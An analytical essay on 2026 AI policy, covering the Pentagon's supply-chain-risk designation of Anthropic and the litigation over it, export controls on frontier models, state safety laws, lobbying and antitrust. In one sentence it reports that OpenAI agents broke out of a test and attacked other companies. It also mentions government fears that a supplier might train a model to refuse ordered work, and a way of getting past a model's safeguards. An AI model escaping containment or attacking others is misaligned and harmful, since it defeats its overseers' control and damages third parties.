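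Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. One law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the designation under that law in March. The Pentagon could still find other contractors, as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* points out.

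On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had warned, in a four-page justification, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once it was running on the department's systems, and the department tested each new model before using it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment, without first giving the company a chance to respond.

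The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In an April order, the court traced Hegseth's decision to Anthropic's refusal and declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges worried that AI models are unpredictable. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

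The court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed.

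Lin and Katsas were partly considering different risks. Anthropic cannot alter a model the department already has, but it trains the next one, and it openly tries to shape how Claude behaves. A general could reasonably want assurance that a supplier with strong views about war will not train its model to refuse an order. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government also kept acting as though it trusted the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, a senior defence official emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

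On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The case was still open in November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain whatever Lin decides. After a ruling by Lin, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the four-page justification, insisted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

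### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a serious argument behind the accusation, which is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a company may decline the military's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

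Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, the department had a practical reason to worry, because it might have had to call a supplier during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

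The argument supports cancelling the contract better than it supports the penalty. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, and Amodei never claimed otherwise. Even a complete victory in court would therefore free Anthropic from the designation without making the military accept the company's limits. Like Google's staff in 2018, Anthropic could decide what it would take part in. It had some influence beyond that only while the department found Claude hard to replace.

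### What rival companies did

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for classified military systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* listed three red lines: the department could not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI said the agreement had more protections than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's, and that it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

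Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that the safeguards were "safety theater". GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance* reports that, after a weekend of public criticism, OpenAI had the contract amended to bar the intentional use of its systems for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and to name the applicable federal laws. Critics cited in Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* still doubted that existing laws and policies would ensure that the limits were followed, which was the problem Amodei had raised during the negotiations.

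Even so, OpenAI's agreement is some evidence for Amodei's idea of a race to the top. OpenAI took the business Anthropic had lost, but it felt it had to promise much the same restraint, and it strengthened the wording when people objected. The evidence would be much stronger if anyone outside the department could check whether the department followed the terms.

Staff at rival companies also took Anthropic's side. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Some filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The signatures came from two companies instead of one but were fewer than in 2018, and OpenAI kept its contract. By then, a company that turned down military work also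 risked government action against the rest of its business.

### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order described this arrangement as voluntary and said it did not create a licensing system.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all its customers.

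Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new model releases. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process set out in law.

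Anthropic got US government controls on its models lifted by making commitments to the government. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a limited group of users return to Mythos 5. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The department lifted the controls four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

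Other companies took notice. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government had asked it to. It waited until July for permission to launch the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence requirement that Congress never passed. The think tank, a critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it fears that officials could secretly favour a friendly company or demand changes to a model's answers.

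Writers with quite different politics agree about the licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open system because companies cannot easily challenge it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted the outcome when Trump signed the order. The government still had not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

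Developers can still hold back their own models, but since June they have not been able to count on releasing them. Anthropic helped bring this about. In April it told officials what Mythos could do to computer security, and the Center for American Progress traces the executive order to that announcement. A safety-minded developer therefore got the government to take a danger seriously, probably sooner than a less open company would have. But Anthropic had no control over what officials did next, and it was the first company they used their new power on.

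### From a company's policy to state law

Safety-minded builders have had more lasting influence through frontier safety frameworks, their written plans for handling dangerous abilities. The idea spread in five steps:

1. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which drew on work by the evaluator now called METR.
2. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.
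3. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies from several countries, including Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set.
4. In September 2025 California passed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers.
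5. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies that never liked the idea now have to follow it, and a new chief executive cannot abandon it. In these two respects, it is the best result that safety-minded people in AI companies can point to.

AI companies and their staff deserve only part of the credit for the rules. METR was outside the companies, and the British government had asked leading developers for written safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Governments were looking for something to require and might have found another model if Anthropic had not supplied one. Anthropic's policy probably made the rules arrive sooner, because lawmakers could say they were requiring only what many companies had already promised.

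Neither state's law includes the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. California's SB 53 requires developers to write down their plans and follow them, but each developer chooses its own limits and can loosen them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law.

### Lobbying against stricter laws

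An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and by letting the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to penalise careless developers before any harm had occurred. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

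More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, some of them against their employers' position. He vetoed it in September 2024. He had heard from both the employees and the companies lobbying him, but the companies could also warn that his state would lose business. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

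Much the same thing happened in New York. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After the industry objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

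Some of the opposition came from people who run safety-minded companies. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Founders with safety concerns gained money and political access by building AI, but did not all use them for the same purpose.

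### A letter from people who stayed

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

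A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies. Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the staff letter's aim, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to slow it (statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

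The companies could easily endorse the letter because it didn't yet ask them to give anything up. It may still prove useful, because rivals that agreed to slow down would need ways to check what each was training, and developing those could take years. The case for the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* is that these methods won't be ready when people need them unless someone lays the groundwork in advance.

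Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, addressed the public and criticised the companies, whereas the letter's signatories addressed officials and could rely on their employers' support. Lawmakers called for regulation, and AI became a prominent subject in the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. Any new law would still need Trump's signature.

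It is hard to separate the resignation's effect from the effects of the letter, the attack in July, and voters' worries about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Exit seems to have done more to get the public's attention, and voice more to produce proposals that companies would accept, but neither had produced a federal law by early December. The government's most forceful action, the June order to Anthropic, came before both, and officials took it because of what the models could do.

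Amodei's proposals of November 2026 go well beyond the staff letter. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for laws requiring risk assessments and outside tests, and for government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his call for a slowdown, but that general support commits them to much less than these rules would.

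### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes companies shaping regulation to serve themselves, usually by hindering competitors. Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, saying it was using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups.

Amodei replied at the time that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic also seems to have been poor at capturing regulators, since in 2026 officials excluded it from military work and made it withdraw its best products.

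The charge of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. A waiting period before using a stronger model mostly restrains whoever is ahead, so much of the burden would fall on Anthropic. Compulsory outside tests would be easier for a company with thousands of employees to pay for than for a new rival, and a slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the current leaders. Evidence of self-interest is a reason to examine a rule's details but not enough to reject it, because a rule can serve a company's interests and still reduce the danger.

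### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. This didn't affect the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, because they weren't selling anything. AI companies that agreed to hold back their next models for six months might be breaking the law, even if their reason was safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to an Associated Press report that month. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

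The subscribers may struggle to prove their case. Courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and competitors who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Calling for legislation is therefore much safer for the companies than privately agreeing to delay their models.

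This gives the government a say over restraint as well as release. If companies want to slow down together, they may need a law that orders it or officials who promise not to prosecute. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies should be exempt from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safe for rivals to share test results and warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. Guidance that let them delay products together would be harder to write, because customers would get those products later.
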